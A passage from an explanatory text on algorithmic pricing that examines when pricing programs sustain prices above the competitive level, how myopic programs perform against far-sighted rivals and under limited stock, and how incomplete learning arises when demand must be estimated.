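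Permanent experiments can cost a seller little. In the linear market, adding a random amount between −0.05 and 0.05 to every price lowers a seller's profit by about 0.0008 per period, or 0.2% of its competitive profit. But the argument assumes that sellers respond to the risk that a rival will experiment more than they do. Two sellers whose prices stay at 0.8 each earn 8% more than under competition, so neither has much reason to start a race to experiment more if it understands that the race ends in competition.

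Lin and Sarıtaç (2025), cited by Baek and colleagues, found that prices can also rise above the competitive level when sellers' programs update at different speeds.

Noise and symmetry both affect the outcome by changing how much of a seller's price variation is independent of its rival's. UCB randomizes only to break ties, so unlike a program that randomizes its prices, it needs noisy sales to separate the two sellers' choices.

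### Independent experiments

Independent randomization therefore works as a remedy, as long as it continues. Light and Wang's sellers hold a central price fixed for a batch of periods, experiment around it, fit a curve to that batch alone and then adjust the central price, so all the variation in the data comes from the experiments. If the experiments are independent across sellers, b is zero and, under certain conditions on demand, prices converge to the competitive level. Baek and colleagues' sellers also experiment independently, but only once, and then combine those data with data from later price changes that are not random.

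Keeping price experiments independent is hard. Light and Wang point out that Amazon limits how often software can send it requests, which pushes sellers to update prices in batches at the same times. Repricing tools often reset prices at night, and sales events such as Black Friday move everyone's prices at once. Simultaneous updates do no harm if each seller draws its own random price. But if two sellers both test a high price in even hours and a low one in odd hours, they have a b of 1.

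### Including the rival's price

The more direct remedy is to add the rival's price to the regression. In the first example, the sellers charge different prices in one period out of four. Those periods let the regression separate the effects of the two prices and, with enough data, recover the true values of −1 and 0.5. If the prices always match, no regression can separate their effects, so this remedy also requires the prices to sometimes move independently.

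Wu and Zeevi find that sellers who include rivals' prices learn the true demand, and that the market converges to the competitive price even if some sellers continue to leave rivals out. They also find that including rivals' prices is more profitable whatever the other seller does. Asker and colleagues found the opposite for synchronous updating, where a seller never gains by switching to the better program. The results differ partly because Wu and Zeevi compare including rivals' prices with the case where sellers ignore rivals and lose profit to permanent experiments, rather than with the case where two such sellers have settled at a high price.

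When sellers account for only some of their rivals, prices can fall below the competitive level. Light and Wang describe small sellers who all track one large seller but not each other. Suppose each small seller's price experiments have a correlation of 0.6 with the large seller's and 0.2 with another small seller's, and all vary equally. Once the regression accounts for the large seller, the effective b between two small sellers is (0.2 − 0.6²)/(1 − 0.6²) = −0.25. Each small seller then overestimates how many customers a price cut would win, and may set its price too low.

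This remedy conflicts with the earlier one of hiding rivals' prices, which prevents a program from punishing price cuts but also causes the bias. The conflict is mild for a program with δ = 0, because it gains nothing from punishing and can safely see the rival's prices. For a far-sighted program, the designer could allow it to use rivals' prices to estimate demand but not to react to a particular cut. Wu and Zeevi's better-informed sellers come close to this, because they respond to the average of all the rival's past prices. In the linear market, if the rival cuts its price by 0.1 for one period after 1,000 periods, that average falls by 0.0001 and the seller's best reply falls by 0.000025, which is far too little to deter such a cut.

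## What happens when only some sellers are short-sighted

A seller might make its program myopic while its rivals keep far-sighted ones, or a regulator's rules might apply to only some of the sellers in a market. In a market with two sellers, a single myopic one rules out the usual kind of collusion, because it undercuts any price above the competitive level. Yet when Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language-model seller with a myopic one, prices still settled about 10% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two patient sellers.

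### A far-sighted leader and a myopic follower

Suppose that in the linear market the myopic seller always charges the best reply to the other seller's last price p, which is 0.5 + 0.25p. A far-sighted seller that keeps its price at p can therefore count on selling

1 − p + 0.5(0.5 + 0.25p) = 1.25 − 0.875p

The leader now loses fewer customers when it raises its price, because the follower raises its own price by a quarter as much. The leader's profit, p(1.25 − 0.875p), is largest at a price of about 0.714.

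| Seller | Price | Profit | Profit gain (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted leader | 0.714 | 0.446 | 0.04 |
| Myopic follower | 0.679 | 0.460 | 0.29 |
| Either, under competition | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 |

The average profit gain is about 0.16, and most of it goes to the follower. The follower charges 0.679 because that is its most profitable price while the leader charges 0.714, not as a threat. The leader could earn 0.448 for one period by cutting its price to 0.670, but the follower would then lower its own to 0.667.

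This works only if the leader values future profits. With a discount factor of δ, its price settles at 1.25/(1.875 − 0.125δ), which is 0.667 at δ = 0, 0.690 at 0.5 and 0.712 at 0.95. Capping the leader's δ at 0.5 therefore removes about half of the price increase that occurs at 0.95.

The follower also has to reply to the leader's last price. If it correctly anticipated the current price instead, the leader would gain nothing by holding its price up, and both would return to 0.667. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) makes this point about sellers who price simultaneously, and shows that the leader can get around this problem by committing to a pricing program that it rarely rewrites.

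### A learning program that faces a fixed rule

A program can learn by trial and error how to lead. In *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, Xu put a Q-learner with δ = 0.95 into the market of Calvano and colleagues, against a rival that followed a fixed rule based on the learner's last price. The fixed rule makes the learner's environment stable, so the usual convergence guarantee for a single Q-learner applies.

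When the follower always charged its myopic best reply, all 1,000 sessions ended with the learner at about 1.70 and the follower at about 1.59, compared with a competitive price of 1.47. The learner's profit gain was 0.18 and the follower's was 0.85. Both gains were larger than in the linear market because the follower's price rose half as much as the learner's, rather than a quarter as much. With δ = 0.5, the learner settled at 1.55 and the follower at 1.51, for gains of roughly 0.11 and 0.28.

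A simpler rule, charging slightly less than the rival's last price, harmed competition more. Many sellers use software that does this. Against a rival that always undercut by one step on the price grid, the learner settled at the monopoly price, with a gain of 0.84 for itself and 1.15 for the undercutter. It had learned that the rival's price would follow its own almost all the way up. With δ = 0.5, the learner raised its price only to about 1.70.

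Xu calls these outcomes tacit collusion, but the label fits poorly when the rival plays a myopic best reply, because that rule isn't designed to reward or punish. Xu's theory also assumes that the rival's rule never charges more than the learner and never lowers its price when the learner raises its own. A rival that reprices erratically would be harder to lead.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

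A better short-sighted program might resist being led. A natural candidate is a no-regret algorithm, which over the long run earns nearly as much per round as the best single price would have earned against the prices the rival actually charged. Unlike the trapped Q-learners, it cannot overlook a profitable price for long. But it takes the rival's past prices as given and does not account for how they would have changed if its own prices had been different.

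*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that having one seller use a no-regret algorithm is not enough to make prices competitive. In the model, two sellers have no costs, and customers buy a fixed total quantity from the cheaper one at any price up to 1. Each seller can observe the probabilities with which the other chooses its prices. The first seller commits to any no-regret algorithm, and the second then picks any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. Both end up with a substantial share of the monopoly revenue, however fine the price grid, whereas competition would leave them with almost nothing.

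For example, the second seller can draw its price at random in every round, with a probability of 0.37/p that the price exceeds p, for any p between 0.37 and 1. It charges exactly 1 in 37% of rounds. At any price p in that range, the learner makes the sale with probability 0.37/p, so it earns 0.37 on average. Changing the second seller's probabilities slightly makes a price just under 1 the most profitable in that range, so the learner settles there. The second seller then has the lower price in 63% of rounds and also earns about 0.37 on average.

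Customers pay 0.74 on average, compared with a monopoly price of 1. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence for the same figure but can prove only much smaller shares. They extend the result to similar goods if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

The second seller's random prices do not depend on anything the learner does, so they cannot contain a threat. The second seller is still far-sighted in one respect, because it passes up a short-term profit that a myopic program would take. When the learner charges just under 1, the second seller could earn almost 1 per round by always charging slightly less, but the learner would soon lower its price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices for identical goods converge to the competitive level when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that favor whichever price has the best record so far.

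They also consider learners that meet a stricter standard, called no swap regret. Such a learner could not have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with another, for example by charging 0.7 whenever it had charged 0.8. Against it, the second seller can pick prices at random with fixed probabilities, chosen so that neither seller would gain by switching to a different algorithm. The high prices therefore result from one seller's commitment to an algorithm whose reactions the other can exploit, rather than from collusion in Harrington's sense or a learning failure.

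### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

The leaders discussed so far benefit only from a follower's normal reactions. A seller that can reprice faster than a myopic rival can do much more, because it can punish the rival before the rival's accounting period ends.

In Brown and MacKay's model, the slow seller must wait one period between price changes and maximizes profit over that period alone. The fast seller installs a program that can respond to the slow seller's price immediately or partway through the period. In their main example, each seller's sales equal 1 minus 0.75 times its own price plus 0.5 times its rival's price. The competitive price is therefore 1, which gives each seller a profit of 0.75, and the monopoly price is 2, which gives each a profit of 1. The table assumes the fast seller is very patient, and "committed" means the program is never rewritten. The fast seller's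 price and both profits in the last row are calculated from Brown and MacKay's formulas.

| The program owner's position | Its price | Rival's price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Committed, no faster | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant reaction, not committed | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
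| Both, rival knows only its own results | 1.60 | 1.73 | 1.07 | 0.87 |

Commitment alone reproduces the leader-follower outcome, but adding the ability to reprice faster roughly doubles prices. The fast program charges 1.93 as long as the slow seller charges 2.15, and switches to its own best reply if the slow seller charges anything else. The slow seller's best alternative is then to charge 1.14, which earns it the same 0.76 as charging 2.15. Brown and MacKay call this coercion, and customers are worse off than under a full cartel. This is the problem of the long accounting period again, except that one seller can exploit it without the other's cooperation.

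The threat works even if the slow seller has no information about it. In the last row, the slow seller uses only its own prices and profits, and moves its price in whichever direction has been raising its profit. The fast program charges about 92% of whatever the slow seller charges, so the slow seller loses few customers by raising its price and gains few by cutting it. Its price climbs to 1.73 because that is its most profitable price given the fast program's rule.

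The effects are largest when the reaction is instant and the owner almost never changes the program. But with full commitment, the fast seller can react halfway through the slow seller's period and still earn about half of what a cartel would make. Even with ten slow rivals, prices in the most extreme case are 18% above the competitive level.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, document that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. The large retailers they studied repriced anywhere from once a week to several times an hour.

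### Would a seller choose to be myopic?

The table gives a seller's profit in the linear market for each combination of its own program and its rival's. These profits show which program each seller would want.

| Own program | Rival myopic | Rival far-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Far-sighted | 0.446 | 0.444 to 0.500 |

The range in the last cell runs from competition to full collusion. A seller facing a far-sighted rival earns more with a myopic program unless two far-sighted programs would reach a profit gain above 0.29. Calvano and colleagues' programs reached a much higher gain, so in this market both sellers would probably choose far-sighted programs.

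If two far-sighted programs would compete with each other, each seller would want the other to lead. Xu compares this to the game of chicken, and under the corresponding formula, each seller chooses a far-sighted program only 11% of the time. A firm that announces a myopic program may therefore be inviting its rival to raise prices, so its choice is not good evidence that it wants to compete.

Suppose instead that both sellers have agreed to be myopic and one secretly lengthens its program's horizon. In the linear market, its profit rises by only 0.4%, while its rival's rises by 3.6%. The seller therefore has little reason to cheat, but its rival would have no reason to complain if it did. The gains from cheating are larger in other settings. The far-sighted seller earns about 9% more than under competition in Xu's simulations, and 61% more in Brown and MacKay's most extreme case. When goods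 are identical, competition leaves almost no profit, so nearly all of a seller's profit could depend on cheating. An agreement would therefore need outside checks on compliance.

A second seller may have less reason to adopt a Q-learner than the first. When Xu let the myopic follower adopt one too, the first seller's profit gain rose from about 0.2 to about 0.9. The second seller, which already had a gain of 0.85, hardly benefited, though customers would lose a good deal from its decision.

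### Does the limit have to cover the whole market?

A limit on how far ahead sellers look generally has to cover every seller to bring prices down to the competitive level. Leaving one of two sellers far-sighted preserves about a sixth of the monopoly gain in the linear market, half in Xu's, and potentially three-quarters with identical goods. A partial limit can still help. In Xu's market, two Q-learners ended with gains of about 0.9 each, while a Q-learner and a myopic rival averaged about 0.5. But the benefit depends on the far-sighted seller having no speed advantage. A rule that covered only slow sellers could leave them open to coercion by a faster, far-sighted rival.

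Research on regret supports this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that prices cannot stay above the competitive level if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret (also called swap regret). If only one does, the other can still manipulate that seller into charging high prices. In response to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the paper argues that auditing both sellers would catch the manipulator. In the example above, the manipulator would be easy to spot because it earns 0.37 per round, when pricing slightly below the learner would have earned it almost 1.

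Even if every program is short-sighted, its owner can still look ahead when choosing its settings. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study two sellers whose programs shift gradually towards whichever of two prices earns more now. The low price always earns more, so both programs eventually reach it. Each owner chooses only how fast its program learns, and takes into account the profit earned before the program gets there.

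In their example, both sellers earn 8 at the high price and −1 at the low price. A seller that undercuts earns 9 and leaves its rival with −3. Cutting the price therefore gains 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one. If one program lowers its price quickly, the other has more to gain from lowering its own and does so faster too. An owner may therefore prefer a slow program when prices start high.

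If both programs start with a 90% chance of charging the high price, and their owners have chosen learning speeds that neither wants to change, the programs take about 2.5/r years to reach competitive prices, where r is the owners' annual discount rate. At a 5% discount rate, that is 50 years. More patient owners choose slower programs, so prices can stay high for as long as matters in practice, even though the programs' objective is myopic.

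The result depends on the market. If undercutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, owners always want their programs to learn faster. The opposite pattern holds in Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' example and in the linear market with prices of 1 and 2/3, but their result also requires the loss when the rival joins in to be large relative to the gain from matching a low price. For very patient owners, their condition implies that this ratio must be at least about 3.7. It is 5 in their example but only 1 in the linear market, so owners in the linear market would probably not slow their programs for this reason. Where the condition holds, a regulator would have to limit how slowly programs learn as well as how far ahead they look.

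## What short-sighted pricing costs when stock or capacity is limited

In the markets described so far, a seller could always serve one more customer, so its main reason to look ahead was to influence its rivals. A hotel with one room left for Saturday has another reason to look ahead. If it sells the room today, it cannot sell to someone who would pay more tomorrow. The opportunity cost of stock is the expected future revenue a seller gives up by selling a unit now.

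Gallego and van Ryzin (1994), in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories with Stochastic Demand over Finite Horizons*, set out the standard theory. Their seller has a fixed stock and a deadline, customers arrive at random, and leftover units are worthless. Let J(n, t) be the most that the seller can expect to earn from n units with time t left. The opportunity cost of a unit is then

J(n, t) − J(n − 1, t)

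and at every moment the seller should choose the price that maximizes

rate of sales × (price − opportunity cost)

Pricing limited stock is like a one-period problem with an added opportunity cost per sale, but the seller can only work out that cost by looking ahead to the deadline. Gallego and van Ryzin prove that the best price is higher when less stock is left or more time remains. A myopic program treats the opportunity cost as zero, and a program with a low δ counts only part of it.

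### One room and ten buyers

Suppose a hotel has ten days to sell one room, and one potential buyer turns up each day. The most each buyer will pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so a price of p makes a sale with probability 1 − p.

On the last day, the best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 on average. On day 9, selling the room means giving up that 0.25. If V is the expected revenue from still having the room tomorrow, a price of p today earns

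(1 − p)p + pV

on average. This is largest at p = (1 + V)/2, where it equals p². With V = 0.25, the best price on day 9 is 0.625 and the expected revenue is 0.391. Repeating the step back to day 1 gives a first price of 0.861 and an expected revenue of 0.741.

A program with a discount factor of δ follows the same steps but multiplies tomorrow's value by δ each time. The table shows the prices it would charge and the undiscounted revenue its owner would receive.

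| δ | Price on day 1 | Price on day 9 | Expected revenue | Loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.4995 | 33% |
| 0.35 | 0.554 | 0.544 | 0.552 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 0.586 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.666 | 0.594 | 0.655 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.800 | 0.619 | 0.732 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.861 | 0.625 | 0.741 | 0% |

A δ of 0.35, which removed most of the price increase in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, therefore costs this hotel about a quarter of its revenue, only a modest improvement on full myopia. On day 1, keeping the room is worth 0.722, but the program calculates its value as 0.107.

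The loss depends heavily on how many buyers are still to come. With two days to sell the room, the myopic hotel earns 0.375 instead of 0.391, a loss of 4%. With 100 buyers, even a program with a δ of 0.95 loses about 15%, because its effective horizon covers only 20 of them. A hotel that updates its price for every visitor to its website would need a δ very close to 1.

The example also assumes that late buyers are like early ones. Airlines often expect passengers who book last to be less sensitive to price. With two buyers, if the most the second would pay could be anything up to 2 instead of 1, the loss from myopic pricing rises from 4% to 11%.

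### Who gets the room

The myopic hotel sells to the first buyer willing to pay 0.5. In 77% of cases, a later buyer would have valued the room more, compared with 34% under the best policy. Someone who arrives on day 6 has a 3% chance of finding the room still free at the myopic hotel and a 40% chance under the best policy.

The average value of the room to whoever gets it, counting an unsold room as zero, is 0.749 with myopic pricing and 0.846 with the best policy. Myopic pricing wastes about 11% of the value achievable with the best policy. But buyers as a group are better off with myopic pricing because they pay less. Their average gain after subtracting the price is 0.250, compared with 0.104 under the best policy. The hotel loses, as do the late buyers who needed the room most.

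Foresight may not increase total value when sellers compete. Betancourt and co-authors found that dynamic pricing raised output but lowered welfare in airline markets with few sellers, according to *Fare Game* (2025), a paper on ticket pricing.

### When foresight adds little

If the hotel has more rooms, selling one is less likely to cost it a later sale:

| Rooms for ten buyers | Best policy | Myopic pricing | Loss |
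|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.741 | 0.500 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.327 | 0.994 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.774 | 1.467 | 17% |
| 5 | 2.303 | 2.192 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.500 | 2.500 | 0% |

At a price of 0.5, about five of the ten buyers will take a room, so a hotel with five rooms sells out only sometimes, and one with ten never does.

Quick replenishment has the same effect. If a shop can reorder an item at any time for 3, selling one costs it 3, and a myopic program already subtracts that from current profit. Foresight about stock also matters less when nothing carries over from one period to the next. *Combined Pricing and Inventory Control Under Uncertainty* notes that supply decisions can then be made separately for each period. A restaurant cannot save tonight's empty table for tomorrow, so filling it tonight does not reduce what it can sell later.

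Gallego and van Ryzin prove that a single price, fixed for the whole season, earns nearly as much as constant adjustment when expected sales are high. This seems to make foresight unimportant in large markets too. If a firm has 400 items and enough demand to sell them all, a suitable fixed price earns at least 97.5% of the best possible revenue. The guarantee is 95% for 100 items and 90% for 25.

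A fixed price can still be forward-looking, however. When demand is high relative to stock, the fixed price in this result is just low enough to sell the whole stock by the deadline, and finding it requires a forecast for the whole season. Their numerical example shows how this price differs from the myopic one. At the myopic price of 1, ten customers would buy on average, and demand falls exponentially as the price rises. The last column is calculated from their formulas.

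| Units in stock | Best fixed price | Share of best revenue at that price | Share at the myopic price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | 94.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.74 | 95.8% | 68% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 98.0% | 92.5% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The myopic loss doesn't shrink as the market grows if stock stays scarce. Suppose customers would buy twice the available stock at the myopic price. With this kind of demand, the price that just sells everything is 1.69, so a myopic seller loses about 41% of its revenue whether it has 100 units or a million.

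Industry figures are harder to interpret. Gallego and van Ryzin cite American Airlines' report that yield management, the practice of adjusting fares and seat availability to demand, raised its revenue by 5%, or about $1.4 billion over three years. That figure covers the whole practice and does not compare it with myopic pricing. Gallego and van Ryzin doubt that continual price adjustment explains most of the gain, because it would add only about 1% or less on moderate to large flights if an airline knew the demand for each flight and could set any price. They think the gain more likely comes from letting an airline with a few fixed fares respond to demand that shifts between days and seasons.

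### The competitive price when stock is scarce

Scarcity can raise prices without any collusion, even between sellers of identical goods. Suppose two identical hotels each have one room left and two days to sell it. One buyer arrives each day, with the same range of values as before, and considers only the cheaper room.

If both hotels still have a room on the last day, competition drives the price to 0. If only one does, it charges 0.5 and earns 0.25 on average. So a hotel that lets its rival make the sale on the first day can expect to earn 0.25 on the last. Neither hotel will sell for less than that on the first day, and each would undercut the other at any higher price. The competitive price on the first day is therefore 0.25, although the one-shot price is 0, and once one hotel sells its room, the other doubles its price to 0.5.

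If one hotel undercuts to 0.20 and makes the sale, the other raises its price the next day. This is the opposite of a punishment, and neither hotel is threatening the other. A competition authority that used the one-shot price as its benchmark might still suspect collusion, first because the price is above cost and then because it rises sharply.

If both hotels are myopic, they charge 0 on the first day, which is below the competitive level, and one of them gives its room away. Each then earns 0.125 on average instead of 0.1875.

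The benchmark for detecting collusion must therefore be the prices that competing sellers would charge given the stock each has left and the time remaining. *Fare Game* credits Gallego and Hu (2014) with analyzing these prices through shadow prices, which measure the value to each seller of one more unit of stock. Even under competition, prices can rise after a sale or after a rival sells out.

### Capacity that renews every period

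The wrong benchmark can make competition look like collusion in simulations as well. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested five learning programs, one using tabular Q-learning and four using neural networks, in several markets, including one with capacity limits. In the capacity-limited market, two sellers with no costs offer identical goods, customers buy 1 − p units in total at a price of p, and neither seller can supply more than 0.6 units per period.

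With the capacity limit, 94% to 100% of each program's 50 runs ended in what the paper classes as collusion, and none ended in competition. Without the limit, the collusive share ranged from 36% to 100%, though only one program ever reached a competitive outcome.

The paper sets the competitive price at 0 in both markets. That is wrong for the capacity-limited market as the paper describes it, because the higher-priced seller serves any demand the lower-priced one cannot meet. If the rival charges 0 and sells 0.6 units, a seller charging 0.2 still sells 0.2 units and earns 0.04. It earns more if the rival charges above 0.2. Each seller can therefore guarantee itself 0.04, while full collusion earns each 0.125. On the paper's scale, perfect competition would produce a profit gain of at least 0.32, so the absence of outcomes that the paper would count as competitive is weak evidence of collusion.

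Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, change the rule so that the higher-priced seller sells nothing. This makes 0 a valid competitive price, but customers the cheaper seller cannot serve then buy nothing, even if the other seller has spare capacity. Over 20 runs, the average profit gain with capacity limits was near 0.5 for table-based Q-learning and about 0.3 for deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table with a neural network. For proximal policy optimization (PPO), which directly adjusts the probability of choosing each price, the gain was about 0.34, compared with roughly zero when capacity was unlimited.

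The increase for PPO could arise without punishment. When both sellers charge 0.2, each earns 0.08. A seller that undercuts slightly would earn almost 0.16 with unlimited capacity but only 0.12 with the limit. The limit roughly halves the gain from undercutting, so a program may be slower to learn to undercut.

In both papers, capacity renews each period, so a sale today does not reduce what the seller can offer tomorrow. A low δ would therefore not lead these sellers to misuse stock. Limiting foresight is expensive when capacity does not renew, as with an airline's seats on a particular flight.

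### Learned collusion before a deadline

Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated two airlines selling seats on the same route. They used Calvano and colleagues' demand formula, scaled up to 1,000 customers per period. Each season lasts 20 periods, and each airline starts with 8,800 seats, or 440 per period. Each airline's pricing program observes the latest prices and the remaining stock. If one airline sells out, its customers can switch to the other.

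To find the competitive benchmark, Friedrich and colleagues let each airline choose its prices for the whole season at once, then searched for price lists that neither airline would want to change. The competitive price is 1.693 in every period, compared with 1.473 when stock is unlimited. The monopoly price is 1.925 in both cases, so scarcity alone raises the competitive price about halfway to the monopoly level. If 1.473 were used as the benchmark, airlines competing at 1.693 would show a profit gain of about 0.69.

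Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of DQN programs over 50,000 seasons and 100 pairs of PPO programs over 1,000 seasons. Both kinds first learned to compete, then gradually raised their prices together. The average collusion index, which combines the two sellers' profit gains, was 0.23 for DQN and 0.43 for PPO. Both are lower than in comparable studies without stock limits.

The benchmark may still be slightly too low, which would inflate the index. Under the paper's demand formula, an airline whose rival always charges 1.693 could earn about 1.7% more by charging 1.81 all season, because the rival would sell out in the 17th period and leave the airline the whole market for the last three. Some of the measured collusion could therefore be ordinary pricing by sellers who expect a rival to sell out.

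The evidence of punishment is also mixed. Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN program to cut its price in the first or ninth period. The rival reacted only slightly, and both programs soon returned to their earlier prices. The program that cut its price broke even over the season, and its rival lost 0.2%. Friedrich and colleagues also examined the programs' responses to many price combinations and found that a program always responds to a rival's cut by lowering its own price. They conclude that rewards and punishments support the high prices. The forced cuts suggest that these punishments are just strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

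In theory, the known end date should prevent collusion at any discount factor δ. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last period, so both sellers compete then. Because they will compete in the last period whatever happens, the threat of doing so cannot deter a price cut in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the start of the season.

The DQN programs followed this argument only near the end of the season, when they cut prices after raising them slowly. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that random exploration is unlikely to lead a program through every step of the reasoning. Longer seasons increased collusion, since they left more time to punish a cut. A deadline is therefore a weak substitute for a low δ unless it is close. It would be weaker still if sellers remembered earlier seasons, because they could then use the next flight to punish a price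 cut.

Discounting future profit also changes the benchmarks in this market, making both the competitive and the monopoly price lower early in the season and higher late in it. Low early prices after a cut in δ might therefore result from the programs assigning less value to their remaining stock rather than from an end to collusion.

If both airlines were myopic, each would charge about 1.47 for 18 periods, sell its last 322 seats at about 2.03 in the 19th, and have none left for the 20th. Each would earn roughly 28% less than at the competitive price of 1.693, while full collusion would earn each only 12% more than at that price.

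Smaller stocks made the programs in the simulations more competitive. The competitive price also gets closer to the monopoly price as stock shrinks, and the two meet when each airline has about 365 seats per period. At that stock level, collusion cannot raise profits, but two myopic airlines would earn roughly 46% less than two that planned for the whole season. A low δ therefore costs sellers the most in markets where there is the least collusion to prevent.

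## What short-sighted pricing costs when demand must be learned or depends on past prices

Even with unlimited stock and no rivals, a seller that doesn't know its demand curve has a reason to look ahead, because the price it charges today determines what it can learn from today's sales. A program that maximizes only current profit gives that information no weight.

When such a program fits a demand curve to its own sales and charges the best price on that curve, it is using certainty-equivalent pricing, so called because the program treats its estimates as certain. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, cite a 2003 report in which the Boston Consulting Group found that myopic pricing was common in many industries and deliberate price experiments were rare.

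### How a wrong price confirms itself

Suppose that a shop has no costs and that its daily sales average 100 − 10p, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 5. The best price is 5, which earns 250 a day. The shop doesn't know this, so it tries a price of 3 on the first day and 5 on the second. It should sell 70 and 50 units, but by chance it sells 75 and 45. The line through these two points is

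120 − 15p

and the best price on that line is 4. The line predicts sales of 60 at that price, and the shop does sell 60 on average, because 100 − 10 · 4 is also 60. Its sales therefore seem to confirm the line. It earns 240 a day and has no reason to change its price.

More days at the same price don't correct the slope, because the shop can learn how customers respond to price only by varying it. Keskin and Zeevi measure information as the sum of squared differences between each price and the average price. The two test days give a total of 2, and a third day at a price of 4 adds nothing. If the shop sells 66 units that day, the fitted line rises a little and the next price is 4.07, which adds only 0.003. The standard error of the slope is 5/√2, or about 3.5, and it barely falls after that. A slope error of at least 5, like the one the shop made, happens about one time in six.

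This is incomplete learning, in which the program stops learning before it has found the best price. If its estimate of the slope stays at −b, its price settles at 100/(10 + b). An estimate of half the true slope gives a price of 6.67, and an estimate of twice the true slope gives 3.33. Each costs the shop 11% of its revenue. Incomplete learning can therefore make prices too low as well as too high.

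### The early theory

McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, studies a seller that knows its demand curve is one of two possibilities. Suppose the seller thinks that 100 − 10p and 140 − 20p are equally likely. The price that maximizes its expected revenue is 4, and both curves predict sales of 60 at that price. The seller therefore cannot learn from its sales which curve is right, so it stays at 4, although the best price is 5 under the first curve and 3.5 under the second. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analyze myopic pricing in this kind of problem. Under mild conditions, the price converges either to the best price or to the one price at which both curves predict the same sales, each with positive probability.

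Other early work studied a slightly different problem, in which a controller tries to bring an outcome, such as a patient's response to a drug, to a fixed target. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties*, simulated certainty-equivalent control and concluded that it finds the right setting, even though its separate estimates of the height and slope of the line converge very slowly, if at all. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, proved that the rule can settle on the wrong setting.

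Maximizing revenue is harder than hitting a sales target, because a shop's sales can match its prediction exactly even when its price doesn't maximize revenue. If the shop only wanted to sell 60 units a day, the wrong line would still lead it to the right price, and selling 60 would confirm the price was right. *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) uses this difference to explain why learning costs more in pricing.

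They also prove that certainty-equivalent pricing can fail when demand is linear in price, with normally distributed noise. In the proof, unlucky early sales drive the price to the seller's upper limit, where it stays. They concede that this may be very unlikely, and that a manager who saw it happen would raise the limit. Their simulations suggest a more serious problem: the price may also settle inside the permitted range, and almost never at exactly the best price.

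The problem also occurs outside shops. *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (2016) gives a numerical example of incomplete learning by an electricity utility trying to learn how its customers respond to prices.

### What learning has to cost

Regret is the expected revenue a seller loses over T periods compared with a seller that knew the demand curve from the start. A shop stuck at a price of 4 loses 10 every day, so its regret grows in proportion to T.

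Keskin and Zeevi prove that if a seller knows neither the intercept nor the slope of a linear demand curve, no pricing policy can make its worst-case regret grow more slowly than √T. When regret grows at that rate, selling for 100 times as long multiplies the total loss by only ten, so the average loss per day falls to a tenth.

The example shows why the loss grows with √T. A price that differs from 5 by x costs the shop 10x² in revenue. Suppose the shop alternates between 4 and 6 for the first 125 of 10,000 days, which costs 10 a day, or 1,250 in total. The remaining error in its estimate of the slope then costs about 0.125 a day on average, or roughly another 1,250 over the rest of the period. The total is about 0.1% of the shop's possible revenue, whereas staying at 4 would cost 4%. Testing for a tenth as long, or ten times as long, would raise the total loss to about 12,600. The best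 number of test days grows with √T, and so does the loss.

A seller loses less money while learning if it already knows part of its demand curve. A bank that has charged the same interest rate for years knows how many loans it sells at that rate, but may not know how many it would sell at another. Keskin and Zeevi show that the smallest possible regret then grows only with log T, provided the old price isn't already the best one. Any move to a better price also gives the seller new information, because it is a move away from the old price. A myopic seller can still get stuck at the old price, where it learns nothing new from further sales.

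A seller that knows the slope of the demand curve and has to learn only its height doesn't need to experiment, because its choice of price doesn't affect how fast it learns (*On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates*, 2021).

### Forcing prices to vary

Keskin and Zeevi repair myopic pricing by requiring each price to differ from the average of all earlier prices by a minimum amount. In period t, the minimum is

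κ / t^(1/4)

where κ is a constant that the designer chooses. If the myopic price is already far enough from the average, the program charges it. Otherwise, the program moves the price away from the average, in the same direction, until the gap reaches the minimum. With κ = 1, the minimum gap is 0.5 on day 16, 0.2 on day 625 and 0.1 on day 10,000.

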